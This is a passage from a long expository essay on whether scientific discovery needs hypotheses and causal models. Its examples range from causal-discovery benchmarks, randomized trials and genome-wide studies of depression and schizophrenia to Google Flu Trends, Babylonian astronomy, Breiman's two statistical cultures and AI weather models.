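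Two variables can be enough under other assumptions. If every effect is linear, there are no hidden common causes, and the random influences do not follow a bell curve, observations determine the whole causal model. For example, suppose X is the roll of one die and Y is the total of that die and a second one. When we predict Y from X, the error comes only from the second die, which is unrelated to X. When we predict X from Y, the best guess is half of Y, but the size of the error depends on Y. It is always zero if Y is 2 or 12, and can be as large as 2.5 if Y is 7. The error is unrelated to the predictor only when we predict the effect from the cause.

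### How well causal discovery works

Researchers seldom know the true arrows for real data, so most tests of these methods use simulated data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists a few exceptions. One is a network of 11 signalling proteins with data from interventions, and another is a set of laboratory devices, called Causal Chambers, whose variables a computer can set directly.

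Success in simulations is a poor guide to success on real data. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on public real-world datasets and 1,200 artificial systems, some generated at random and others based on practical processes or scientific formulas. The rankings changed considerably from one kind of test to another, no method was best throughout, and success on the random systems did not reliably carry over to real data. Some of the newest programs are trained on huge numbers of simulated systems, so they may do well on a test partly because it resembles their training.

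A program can even score well in a simulation for reasons unrelated to causes. In many standard simulations, each variable adds its own noise to that of its causes, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Kugler and colleagues include a program in their comparison that exploits this by sorting the variables by variance. Outside a simulation, a researcher could change this order by switching from metres to millimetres. Kugler and colleagues also tested a program called FLOP on chains of 50 variables in which no variable had more than one cause. It found which variables were connected but could only choose the arrows' directions at random, as theory predicts.

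Jonnalagedda and Baidya (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, checked how well one real dataset met the requirements. The dataset covered 71 kinds of corporate action and 11 financial-statement items for 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters. Forty of the 71 actions had too few cases to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Revenue and balance-sheet items behaved almost like random walks, in which each value is the last one plus a random change, and such series often look correlated even when they are unrelated. Jonnalagedda and Baidya also adjusted for the causes in a diagram drawn by experts, but most of the associations that the experts did not consider direct effects remained. Either the data violated the assumptions or the experts were wrong, and the data cannot show which.

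Causal discovery therefore shows that a researcher can sometimes learn about causes from observations without starting from a specific causal model. In practice, though, it is better at suggesting models to test than at establishing them.

### Do randomized experiments need a causal model?

Researchers who can intervene need to assume much less about causes beforehand. The reviewer in Boston Review pointed out that a randomized trial can provide evidence of causation without an initial hypothesis about it. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gets a cat, calm people are no more likely to get one than nervous people, and the same is true of every other characteristic, including those nobody has thought of. The beta-carotene trial, for example, showed the opposite of what most researchers had hoped.

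Such a trial is consistent with Cartwright's rule because it relies on some causal knowledge. The researchers know that the coin toss decided who got a cat, and they assume that the toss affected blood pressure only through the cats. If volunteers who lost the toss were so disappointed that their blood pressure rose, cats would seem better for blood pressure than they are. But the researchers can make this assumption about the experiment without any idea of how cats might affect blood pressure.

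Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton nevertheless argue that "any special status for RCTs [randomized controlled trials] is unwarranted". Their first main point is that the groups in any single trial may differ by chance, so the estimate can be far from the true average effect. Their second is that a result from one population may not hold in another. Chance imbalance is a reason to run large trials and report accurate margins of error, and it affects observational studies too. The second point is harder to answer. Suppose cats lower blood pressure by 6 mmHg in people who live alone and by 1 mmHg in everyone else. If 80% of the volunteers live alone, the trial will find an average effect of 5 mmHg. In a town where only 20% live alone, the average would be 2 mmHg.

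Researchers can do this sum only if they know that living alone is the difference that matters. Deaton and Cartwright conclude that applying a trial's results elsewhere requires a complete and correct causal model, which the trial was meant to make unnecessary. Pearl welcomed their attack on the supremacy of trials but disagreed with this conclusion. In his view, researchers need to know how the populations differ, and they may understand that quite well without knowing why people choose to own cats. Mayo added, in a reply on her blog, where Pearl's comments also appeared, that it is extremely important to learn about causes in the experiment's own population, even if the result doesn't apply elsewhere.

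Researchers most need a causal model when they cannot intervene. They cannot, for example, assign children at random to smoke for forty years. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) gives the standard rival explanation for the link between smoking and cancer, which is a gene that causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about observations. It can show whether, if a given causal diagram were right, observations would settle a question like this one.

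### Pearl's case against data-fitting

Pearl thinks that most statisticians and machine-learning researchers neglect causal models. He calls their approach "data-fitting" because it looks for the basis of good decisions in the data themselves. He contrasts it with "data-interpreting", which uses data as a clue to the processes that produced them. His example in *Data versus Science* (2020) is COVID-19 figures from Italy and China. A system that interpreted these figures would attribute some of the disparities to political leadership, unreliable tests or dishonest reporting, and adjust for those before drawing conclusions about Spain.

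Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, gave three arguments for combining the two approaches. The first is expediency. Learning everything from data is too slow, and in a pandemic people have to act on sparse data by using what they already know about how diseases spread. The second is transparency. A machine must store its knowledge in a form it can use to answer the questions people will ask, and it cannot answer questions about interventions from a table of correlations. The third is explainability. The people who use the results think in terms of cause and effect, so machines have to present them in those terms.

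These are good reasons to use causal models, but only the argument from transparency depends on Claim 2. The argument from expediency is about speed, and would weaken if data became plentiful. The argument from explainability is about users, who might want explanations even if a machine could decide everything correctly without them.

Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine could answer a question such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" Chatbots now answer such questions routinely, but they learned from text in which people reported experiments and argued about causes. Their answers are therefore consistent with Cartwright's slogan, "no causes in, no causes out."

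### Where did the first causal model come from?

If causal conclusions always need causal assumptions, it is hard to see how anyone could have reached the first causal conclusions. According to the review in Boston Review, Pearl lets researchers take their models from background knowledge, plausible conjectures or even blind guesses. Relying on background knowledge leaves open how people acquired that knowledge. A guess is a better starting point because a researcher can assume a model and look for evidence against it. But a researcher who only guessed and observed would never be able to tell the copying model from the hidden-coin model.

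Acting on things can show what causes what. Pearl himself says that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things. A baby who shakes a rattle and hears a noise has done a small experiment, which she can repeat. She does not need a theory of rattles, but she does have to treat the shaking as her own doing and not as a side effect of whatever makes the noise. She need not have inferred this, since she may have been born expecting it.

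That expectation would also have to come from somewhere, and evolution is the obvious candidate. Pearl accepts that the view he opposes, on which all knowledge comes ultimately from sensory data, "may be a valid model of the evolutionary process". But he thinks it is a bad strategy for research because evolution is so slow. Evolution took millions of years to produce the eyes of eagles, while people developed eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand. Pearl attributes this speed to people's ability to imagine how things might be different.

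The concession is smaller than it looks, because evolution does not work by passive observation. Animals act, and those that act on false expectations about the results tend to leave fewer descendants. Still, the concession means that the first causal knowledge need not have come from an earlier causal model. Someone who can intervene may also discover a cause before she has any hypothesis about it, as Dufay did in his experiments with electricity.

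## Have searches without a hypothesis made discoveries?

Dufay could rub any material he liked and see what happened, but researchers who want to know which genes affect depression can't change people's genes to find out. Instead they look for differences in DNA, called variants, that are more common in people who have had depression than in people who haven't. In a candidate-gene study, they test variants in a gene they picked because a biological hypothesis implies that it matters. In a genome-wide association study, they test variants all along the DNA without any hypothesis about which ones matter.

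### Choosing genes by hypothesis

The favourite candidate gene for depression was the one for the serotonin transporter, a protein that returns the chemical messenger serotonin to nerve cells. Many antidepressants block this protein, and laboratories could easily tell the gene's short version from its long one. Early studies linked the gene to depression, but later results conflicted. In 2003 the psychologist Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered an explanation, reporting that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version. Other researchers had cited their paper more than 8,000 times by 2018.

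By 2013, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for an association with major depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. They had pooled the published results for 26 of these genes, and the association was statistically significant for seven, including the serotonin transporter gene.

In 2019 a team of geneticists checked the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression. They had data on between 62,138 and 443,264 people, depending on how they measured depression. For 16 of the genes, they tested one well-known variant against up to eight measures, such as lifetime diagnosis and current severity. Only one result passed their significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. Each copy of a variant in the gene COMT was associated with symptoms about 2% less severe. They ran about 120 of these tests, so they could expect 0.4 such results by chance.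 The serotonin transporter gene did not pass the threshold on any measure, and no variant had a detectably different effect in people who had experienced trauma or poverty. One dopamine receptor gene was associated with depression in one of two datasets. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger association with depression than genes picked at random.

In the same data, people who had suffered abuse as children had about 65% higher odds of depression. The measures of depression were therefore good enough to detect that link, though defenders of candidate genes had argued that big studies measure depression too crudely. The team also simulated a study in which half the diagnoses were random, and found that they would still almost certainly have detected effects large enough for a study of 1,000 people to find.

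The earlier studies were much too small. In a genome-wide study of depression published in 2018, the variant with the strongest evidence raised the odds of depression by 4.4%. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power at the 0.05 level takes about 34,100 people. A review of 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009 found a median sample of 345. A study of 345 people has about 6% power to detect such an effect, so a significant result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by about 1.2, compared with 16 for a study with 80% power. In the same review, 96% of new findings were significant, but only 27% of attempts to repeat them gave significant results.

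The biological hypotheses were reasonable given what people knew in the 1990s, but they turned out to be no better than random guesses about which genes matter. Nobody could have learned this from the samples used, which were a hundred times too small.

### Testing a million variants

In a genome-wide study, researchers test whether the number of copies of each variant a person has (none, one or two) is related to the trait. The relationship is usually very weak. If the 2018 study's strongest variant were on 50% of the relevant chromosomes in people without depression, it would be on about 51% in people with depression.

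Geneticists correct for about a million tests by using a significance threshold of 5 in 100 million, which makes up for the lack of a hypothesis. Suppose that one variant in 10,000 affects a trait, and that the study has only a 10% chance of detecting each such variant. A significant result then multiplies the odds that a variant affects the trait by 0.1/0.00000005, or two million, which raises them from 1 in 10,000 to about 200 to 1. Meeting this threshold requires an enormous sample. The 2018 study compared 135,458 people who had had depression with 344,901 who had not.

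The 2019 team tested the 16 strongest findings from a version of that study on new people, using the same threshold as for the candidates. Three passed. The team expected only two to seven to pass because most of the effects were so small, and chance alone would have produced an average of 0.05 passes. The candidates had done worse, even though each had up to eight chances to pass.

Genome-wide studies have since linked dozens to hundreds of regions of the genome to depression, according to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*. For schizophrenia, the count has risen from just over 100 regions in 2014 to 287 in one of the largest recent studies, cited in *Microdosing Psychedelics to Restore Synaptic Density in Schizophrenia*. In *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) analysed 100,526 genome-wide studies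 of a wide range of traits. They linked 15,641 genes, or 78% of all protein-coding genes, to at least one trait, and 8,285 to at least one disease. The number of associations showed no sign of levelling off.

### Do the findings lead to drugs?

Only about 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials reach the market. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) matched 29,476 combinations of a drug target and a disease with results from genetic studies. A combination had genetic support if variation in the gene for the target was associated with the same disease or a very similar trait. Drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first phase of trials to the market. The ratio was highest (3.7) for evidence from a database of mostly rare diseases caused by single genes, but was above 2 for every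 source of evidence, including genome-wide studies.

Researchers discovered most of the genetic support after companies had started developing the drugs. This makes the result more convincing in one respect, because companies could not have favoured those drugs because of evidence that did not yet exist. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that the result does not show how much a company would gain by using genetic support to choose its next target. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that it did for diseases caused by single genes.

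Tsepilov and colleagues reported a higher ratio, 4.8, for targets where the associated variant alters the protein and the gene is linked to diseases in two to five areas of medicine. But they found this combination by examining drugs whose results were already known, so it still needs a test on drugs whose trials have not finished.

Even with a higher chance of success, most associations may never lead to drugs. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues counted 217 genes that genome-wide studies had found before 2020. Five were targets of drugs on the market, and four of these also had support from single-gene diseases. Of the 645 genes found since then, only two were targets of marketed drugs.

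### If almost every gene matters a little

Felin and colleagues argued in the dispute over the gorilla that no one can explore data without a hypothesis. They object that most of the associations found by genome-wide studies are small. They also argue that more data will make the estimates more stable but will not identify the causes that a physiological explanation needs.

They also cite the "omnigenic" model, which the geneticists Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed in 2017. According to this model, the genes in a cell are so interconnected that almost any gene active in the relevant tissue has some effect on a trait. If so, a long list of associated genes may reveal little about a particular disease. The 78% figure is consistent with the model but is weak evidence for it, because Tsepilov and colleagues covered nearly 5,000 diseases and measurements. Most genes could be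 linked to at least one of these even if each depended on only a few genes.

The objection about effect size is the weaker one. Minikel and colleagues found that targets with small genetic effects were as likely to succeed as those with large ones. For example, *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* notes that genome-wide studies of cholesterol identified the gene for the enzyme that statins block. A drug can change a protein's activity a great deal even when a variant changes the activity of the protein's gene only slightly.

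The objection about explanation is stronger. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so an association identifies a stretch of DNA rather than a cause. Tsepilov and colleagues use a program to predict the most likely gene in each stretch, and about one in nine of its predictions was wrong when they tested it on known cases. Even identifying the right gene doesn't explain how a variant causes disease.

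### From an association to a mechanism

The strongest genetic association with schizophrenia is in a region of chromosome 6 that contains hundreds of genes, many of them involved in immunity. In *Schizophrenia risk from complex variation of complement component 4*, Sekar, Bialas and colleagues (2016) traced part of this association to the gene C4. They suspected C4 because the association peaked near it in several groups of patients, and because another gene associated with schizophrenia helps regulate it.

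C4 has two types, C4A and C4B, and people differ in how many copies they have of each. Some copies also contain a stretch of viral DNA. Sekar and colleagues measured C4 activity in post-mortem brain tissue and found that it rose with the number of copies. They then used genetic data from 28,799 people with schizophrenia and 35,986 without it to compare the four common forms of the C4 region. The riskiest form carried 1.27 times the risk of the safest, and the more active a form made C4A, the higher its risk. Each form carried about the same risk whatever the surrounding DNA, which suggests that C4 itself was responsible, not a neighbouring gene.

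If more C4A activity raises the risk, people with schizophrenia should have more of it on average. In brain tissue from 35 patients and 70 other people, median C4A activity was 1.4 times as high in the patients. Sekar and colleagues also studied young mice, whose brains normally remove surplus connections between nerve cells as they develop. The brains of mice without C4 removed fewer. Adolescents also lose many of these connections, and schizophrenia usually begins in late adolescence or early adulthood, so Sekar and colleagues proposed that too much C4A may cause the brain to remove too many.

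The last step is the least certain, because the mouse experiments show that C4 helps to remove connections but not that an excess of it causes schizophrenia. Recent studies of spinal fluid support part of this explanation but complicate the rest. A Swedish group had found more C4A, but not more C4B, in patients with a first episode of psychosis. Arjmand, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence of C4A and C4B in first-episode psychosis*, compared 113 such patients with 90 healthy people. In the healthy people, C4A levels rose and fell with those of C1Q, the protein that starts the chain of reactions C4 belongs to, but in the patients the two were unrelated. An earlier study of an overlapping sample had also found less C1Q in patients. Arjmand and colleagues say the extra C4A may reflect a broader disturbance of the immune system.

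A search without a hypothesis therefore showed researchers where to look, and they needed a series of hypotheses to get from there to a possible mechanism. Researchers have rarely got that far. Sekar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that few genome-wide associations had been traced to specific variants with known effects.

### Causal knowledge in the design

Genome-wide studies have an advantage that the cat survey lacks. People inherit their DNA at conception, and nothing that happens to them later can change which variants they inherited. This rules out one of the usual explanations for a correlation:

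```
Possible:      variant  →  trait

Possible:      variant  ←  ancestry  →  trait

Impossible:    variant  ←  trait
```

Ancestry can still be a confounder. In a city with many residents of East Asian descent, any variant that is more common in East Asia will correlate with eating with chopsticks, even if it has no effect on how anyone eats. Researchers can estimate ancestry from the overall pattern of a person's DNA and adjust for it, as the 2019 team did. They can also compare siblings, who have the same ancestors but inherit different variants by chance, which makes the comparison close to a randomized experiment.

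Genome-wide studies are therefore no counterexample to Claim 2. Researchers have no hypothesis about which variants matter, but they know from biology, not from the data, that any causation between a variant and a trait must run from the variant to the trait.

### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, five months after Anderson declared the end of theory, Google launched a service that used people's searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's estimates were only a day behind.

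Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explained how they chose the search terms. They took the 50 million most common searches and tested each one separately to see how well its weekly frequency matched the CDC's figures in nine regions. The procedure used no knowledge about flu. They ranked the searches by how well they matched and found that adding up the top 45 gave the best estimates. All 45 seemed to be about flu or related illnesses, but 19 of the next 55 were not. They included searches about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter. The final model was

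logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε,

where P is the share of visits to doctors that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that are among the 45, logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), and ε is the error. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the two β coefficients to data from 2003 to 2007. On 42 later weeks that they had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

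The service then failed twice, in opposite directions. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared its estimates with the CDC's figures for flu-like visits above the level expected without an epidemic:

| Epidemic | Version of the model | Google's estimate as a share of the CDC's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (swine flu) | Original | 3% |
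| Autumn 2009 (swine flu) | Updated | 74% |
| Winter 2012–13 | Updated | 268% |

The original model missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic almost completely. Google changed the search terms that autumn, but the new model's estimates of flu were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), the political scientist David Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, Google had picked the best matches among 50 million searches to fit only 1,152 data points, so some of the matches probably had nothing to do with flu. They called the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector", which would explain why it missed an epidemic in spring. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest additional searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a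 cough. Both changes could have increased searches for flu even when no more people had it.

The second reason is plausible but unproven. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, as their explanation implies. They could not test it directly because Google never published the model's 45 search terms. A brief panic would not account for two years of overestimates, which weakens the more common explanation that alarming news had made healthy people search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that this could happen.

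### Why one search lasted and the other didn't

Both searches began with a huge number of possibilities, tested them one at a time, and checked the strongest results on new data. Google's model did better in its first check than the depression variants did in theirs.

A stricter threshold removes coincidences, so it would have helped the candidate-gene studies, whose findings were mostly chance. It would not have fixed Google's model, because searches about basketball really do go up in the flu season. The time of year causes that correlation, and a stricter threshold does not remove confounders.

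The check on new data was also weaker than it looked. The 1,152 data points came from only four winters, and the 42 weeks of new data added a similar fifth. None of the five included a pandemic that began in spring. In a genome-wide study, by contrast, each unrelated person is a separate piece of evidence, and researchers can test a finding in another country, where doctors and habits are different.

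The measurements differed too. If a laboratory reads someone's DNA again in ten years, it will find the same inherited variants. A search for "flu" may mean that someone is ill, has seen the news, or has clicked on a suggestion, and the proportions change over time. Statisticians call this kind of problem distribution shift: conditions change, so that new data differ systematically from the data used to build the model. Here is a simple causal model of searching:

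```
flu  →  searches about flu  ←  news, Google's suggestions
```

Anyone who had drawn a causal diagram of flu searches could have predicted that the relationship between flu and searches would change whenever the news or Google's search suggestions changed. Google's engineers needed to know what besides flu makes people search, but they did not need a theory of how flu spreads.

The failure doesn't show that predictions need an explanatory theory. Lazer and colleagues found that a projection from the CDC's earlier reports and the time of year, which also used no theory of flu, had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data did contain useful information. Their reply to other researchers later that year, *Twitter* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), added that the problems of Google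 Flu Trends were not inherent in big data.

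## Is accurate prediction knowledge if nobody can explain it?

Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from past records, much as the projection that beat Google's model predicted flu. For about six centuries, scribes kept diaries of the moon, the planets and the weather, which *Globalization of Ancient Knowledge* describes as the foundation of Babylonian astronomy. Eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days, a pattern that can be found in such records. For example, total lunar eclipses occurred on 28 October 2004 and 8 November 2022.

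The Babylonians used arithmetic for finer predictions. In one of their systems, the distance the sun moves through the zodiac in a month grows by 18 minutes (sixtieths of a degree) each month until it reaches a maximum of 30 degrees 2 minutes, then shrinks by 18 minutes a month until it reaches a minimum. If the sun moves 29 degrees 50 minutes this month, adding 18 minutes gives 30 degrees 8 minutes. That is 6 minutes over the maximum, so the astronomer subtracts 6 minutes from the maximum and predicts 29 degrees 56 minutes. The rule works quite well, although it doesn't explain why the sun seems to speed up and slow down.

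The Ionian Greeks, on the coast of modern Turkey, had explanations but predicted little. In the fifth century BC, Anaxagoras held that the moon gets its light from the sun and goes dark when something blocks that light. Because he thought the Earth was flat, he needed unseen bodies besides the Earth to account for all lunar eclipses. His account gave no dates for eclipses. In *The Fabric of the Heavens*, according to a summary on Science 2.0, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin and the historian June Goodfield argued that the Babylonians predicted very well but could not explain why their predictions worked, while the Greeks were obsessed with explanation and predicted badly for a long time. Toulmin concluded elsewhere that forecasting is a craft and that the heart of science is the attempt to understand.

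That may be a reasonable view of what science is for, but it does not show that the Babylonians lacked knowledge. They knew when the moon might go dark, while Anaxagoras was wrong about the Earth and about the unseen bodies. Greek astronomers later adopted Babylonian figures for the moon's cycles. But an explanation can lead to conclusions that a table of dates cannot. Aristotle noticed that the Earth's shadow on the moon always has a curved edge, and took this as evidence that the Earth is a sphere.

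### Kepler's laws before Newton

Kepler is a more awkward case for Claim 3, because he did have an explanation. He thought that the sun rotates and sweeps the planets around with a force. That explanation was wrong, but his laws survived. If Claim 3 requires only some explanation, a mistaken one was enough to turn Kepler's laws into knowledge. If it requires a true one, nobody had that knowledge until Newton. And Newton could not explain gravity, so by the same standard his law was only a collected fact. Explanations always end in something unexplained, so a strict Claim 3 would leave no scientific knowledge at all. Its defenders could make an exception for laws that explain other findings, as Newton's did, but that would concede that an unexplained finding can be knowledge.

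Newton's theory did add something that Kepler's laws lacked. Kepler's third law says that the square of the time a planet takes to go round the sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. The square and the cube are equal if we measure time in Earth years and distance in multiples of the Earth's distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth, so its year should last √(5.2³) = 11.9 Earth years, which it does. But the same calculation for Jupiter's moon Io, using its distance from Jupiter, gives an orbit of about 80 minutes, and Io actually takes 42 hours.

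Jupiter's moons follow the same law with a different constant, and Kepler could not derive one constant from the other. In Newton's theory the constant depends on the mass of the body at the centre, so comparing the two constants shows that the sun is about a thousand times as heavy as Jupiter.

### Is prediction enough?

Instrumentalists hold that a theory is a tool for predicting observations, and that science does not have to settle whether the theory describes a hidden reality. The theologian Andreas Osiander took this position in the unsigned preface he added to Copernicus's book in 1543, writing that astronomers' hypotheses need not be true or even probable if the calculations agree with what people observe. Poincaré was similarly unconcerned about whether the ether existed.

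A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch imagined an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment but gave no reasons. An engineer could describe a spaceship to the oracle and learn that it would explode on take-off, but not how to improve the design. An instrumentalist might reply that she could ask about other designs until one worked, which is practical if there are a few thousand. But 100 yes-or-no choices give about 10³⁰ designs, so she would need some idea of which choices matter.

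Unlike the Babylonian tables, Deutsch's oracle can also predict the effects of interventions. An instrumentalist has good reason to want such predictions, so she can accept Claim 2 and value causal models highly. She rejects only Claim 3, because she values a causal model for what it predicts.

### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians have had their own version of this dispute. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided them into two cultures. Most, 98% by his estimate, assume a formula for how nature produces an outcome, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and use the data to estimate the weights. When Breiman told a prominent statistician about a new method based on decision trees, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?" Members of the smaller culture treat nature as a black box and look for any algorithm that predicts well on cases they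 have set aside. Breiman, who had worked as a consultant for thirteen years, was one of them.

His main complaint was that conclusions from a formula are about the formula, and may be wrong about nature if the two are not alike. He thought the best test of likeness was accuracy on new cases. One of his examples was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 facts about each. He compared logistic regression, a standard formula, with a random forest, in which many classification trees, each built with some randomness, vote on every patient:

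| Method | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, its top two variables | 22.9% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |
| Random forest, either of its top two variables alone | 14.3% |

Doctors find logistic regression easier to interpret, but the two variables it singled out predicted survival less accurately than assuming that every patient would live. A model that predicts so badly is a poor guide to which variables matter in hepatitis.

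But an accurate model can also be a poor guide. The forest's top two variables were highly correlated, so either could stand in for the other, and the forest cannot show which of them, if either, doctors should try to change. Breiman himself described the Rashomon effect, which he named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a formula, and many of these formulas may predict about equally well while suggesting that different variables are important.

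The British statistician David Cox replied that a black box might be best for short-term economic forecasts or for predicting floods as they develop. But people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. Cox's example was how cutting medical X-rays by 10% would affect American cancer rates. He thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about these cases but disagreed that statisticians should therefore generally start from a formula, because genetics and astronomy were producing data too complex for anyone to guess a good one.

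Bradley Efron of Stanford had a different objection, that most statistical surveys are ultimately meant to identify causes. The post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, he wrote, but "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes". Breiman answered that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith one can have in the variables it picks out as important. That is true if "important" means useful for prediction, but it doesn't follow that those variables are causes, since even a barometer that predicted storms perfectly would not cause them.

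Twenty years later, Robert Kass wrote in *The Two Cultures* that Breiman had used one component of science to mischaracterize the whole. *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2020), a blog on causal inference, was more favorable. It called Breiman's case for algorithmic prediction justified, given what researchers now know about combining machine learning with causal models.

### An unexplained hurricane forecast

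Hurricane forecasters now use both of Breiman's approaches. Their physics-based models solve equations for how air and heat move. Google DeepMind's model instead learned from nearly 20 terabytes of past weather data and from records of nearly 5,000 storms.

In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported the learned model's results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Its errors in predicting a storm's position five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. It predicted storm strength about as accurately as the official forecasts did, but another of the center's forecasting aids, which blends several models, was the most accurate.

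The comparison is a little unfair to the official forecasters, who knowingly give up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes that would confuse people planning an evacuation. But they could also look at DeepMind's forecasts before making their own. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

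In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted that it would go to the western Florida Panhandle. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, quotes the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy as saying that this kind of success makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable", because they like to know why an answer is right. Google DeepMind's own *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open question how the model can be so accurate when it needs data only on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, about 100 times coarser than traditional models use.

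Unlike the Babylonians, who followed a procedure anyone could check but could not explain eclipses, meteorologists can explain a great deal about hurricanes but not how the model arrives at a particular forecast. People in Florida could still learn from the forecast where Isaias was going, and they had good reason to believe it because the model's past errors are public. Under Claim 3, that forecast would not count as knowledge until somebody worked out what happened inside the network.

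The model is much weaker evidence for Claim 4, because physical theory shaped the data it was trained on. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that physics-based models had built the baseline on which the AI models were trained. ERA5, the standard record of past weather, is a reconstruction that combines measurements with a physical model of the atmosphere.

### Weather beyond the training data

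A record of accurate predictions is less reassuring if conditions change. Physicists expect the equations of motion to hold in a storm stronger than any yet observed, but a neural network might have learned patterns that hold only in ordinary storms.

In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed all category 3 to 5 storms from the training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet, then had it forecast category 5 storms. It badly underestimated their strength. But when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast strong storms there to some extent, because it had learned from those in other basins.

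Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2026 when they compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) objected that these models give a single forecast, which tends towards the average of what might happen. Suppose the evidence supports equal chances of 36°C and 44°C. If a model must give one number, 40°C minimizes its average squared error. On days when the temperature reaches 44°C, the forecast will be 4 degrees too low, and anyone who looks only at record days will conclude that the model can't predict records. It is fairer to test whether a model gives records the right probability, and to count false alarms as well as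 misses.

Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts. They counted a temperature or wind speed in 2022 as a record if it went beyond the local extreme for that month since 1979. The AI models beat the leading physics-based system on record heat and cold at almost every range from two to ten days ahead. Their lead grew for more extreme heat records, partly because the physics-based system predicted such records too often, but it shrank for more extreme wind records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found that such models did better on record heat, and confirmed this with weather station measurements.

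These results rebut the claim that AI models generally fail beyond past extremes, but they do not contradict Sun's experiment. A local record may be ordinary weather elsewhere. A temperature that would break the record in Paris is common in Delhi, so training data from the whole world includes many examples of it. Sun and colleagues had removed strong storms in every region from their training data, so their model had no examples to learn from.

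DeepMind's cyclone forecasts also have a weakness that depends on the training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the design behind these forecasts, predicted positions better than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate the strongest winds. ERA5 underestimates them too, and FGN's winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on other data. Someone who knows where a model's data came from can therefore anticipate some of its mistakes, even if they can't explain why it predicts well.

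### Orbits without gravity

Researchers can check a network against a known law by training it on data simulated from that law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting suns, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on 10 million sequences of their positions. When the transformer predicted where planets would go next in solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

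Like Kepler's laws, the network predicted orbits well. Vafa and colleagues tested whether it had also learned the force law that Newton used to explain them. They trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already relied on masses and distances should have learned this from a few examples, but its force predictions for our solar system were poor.

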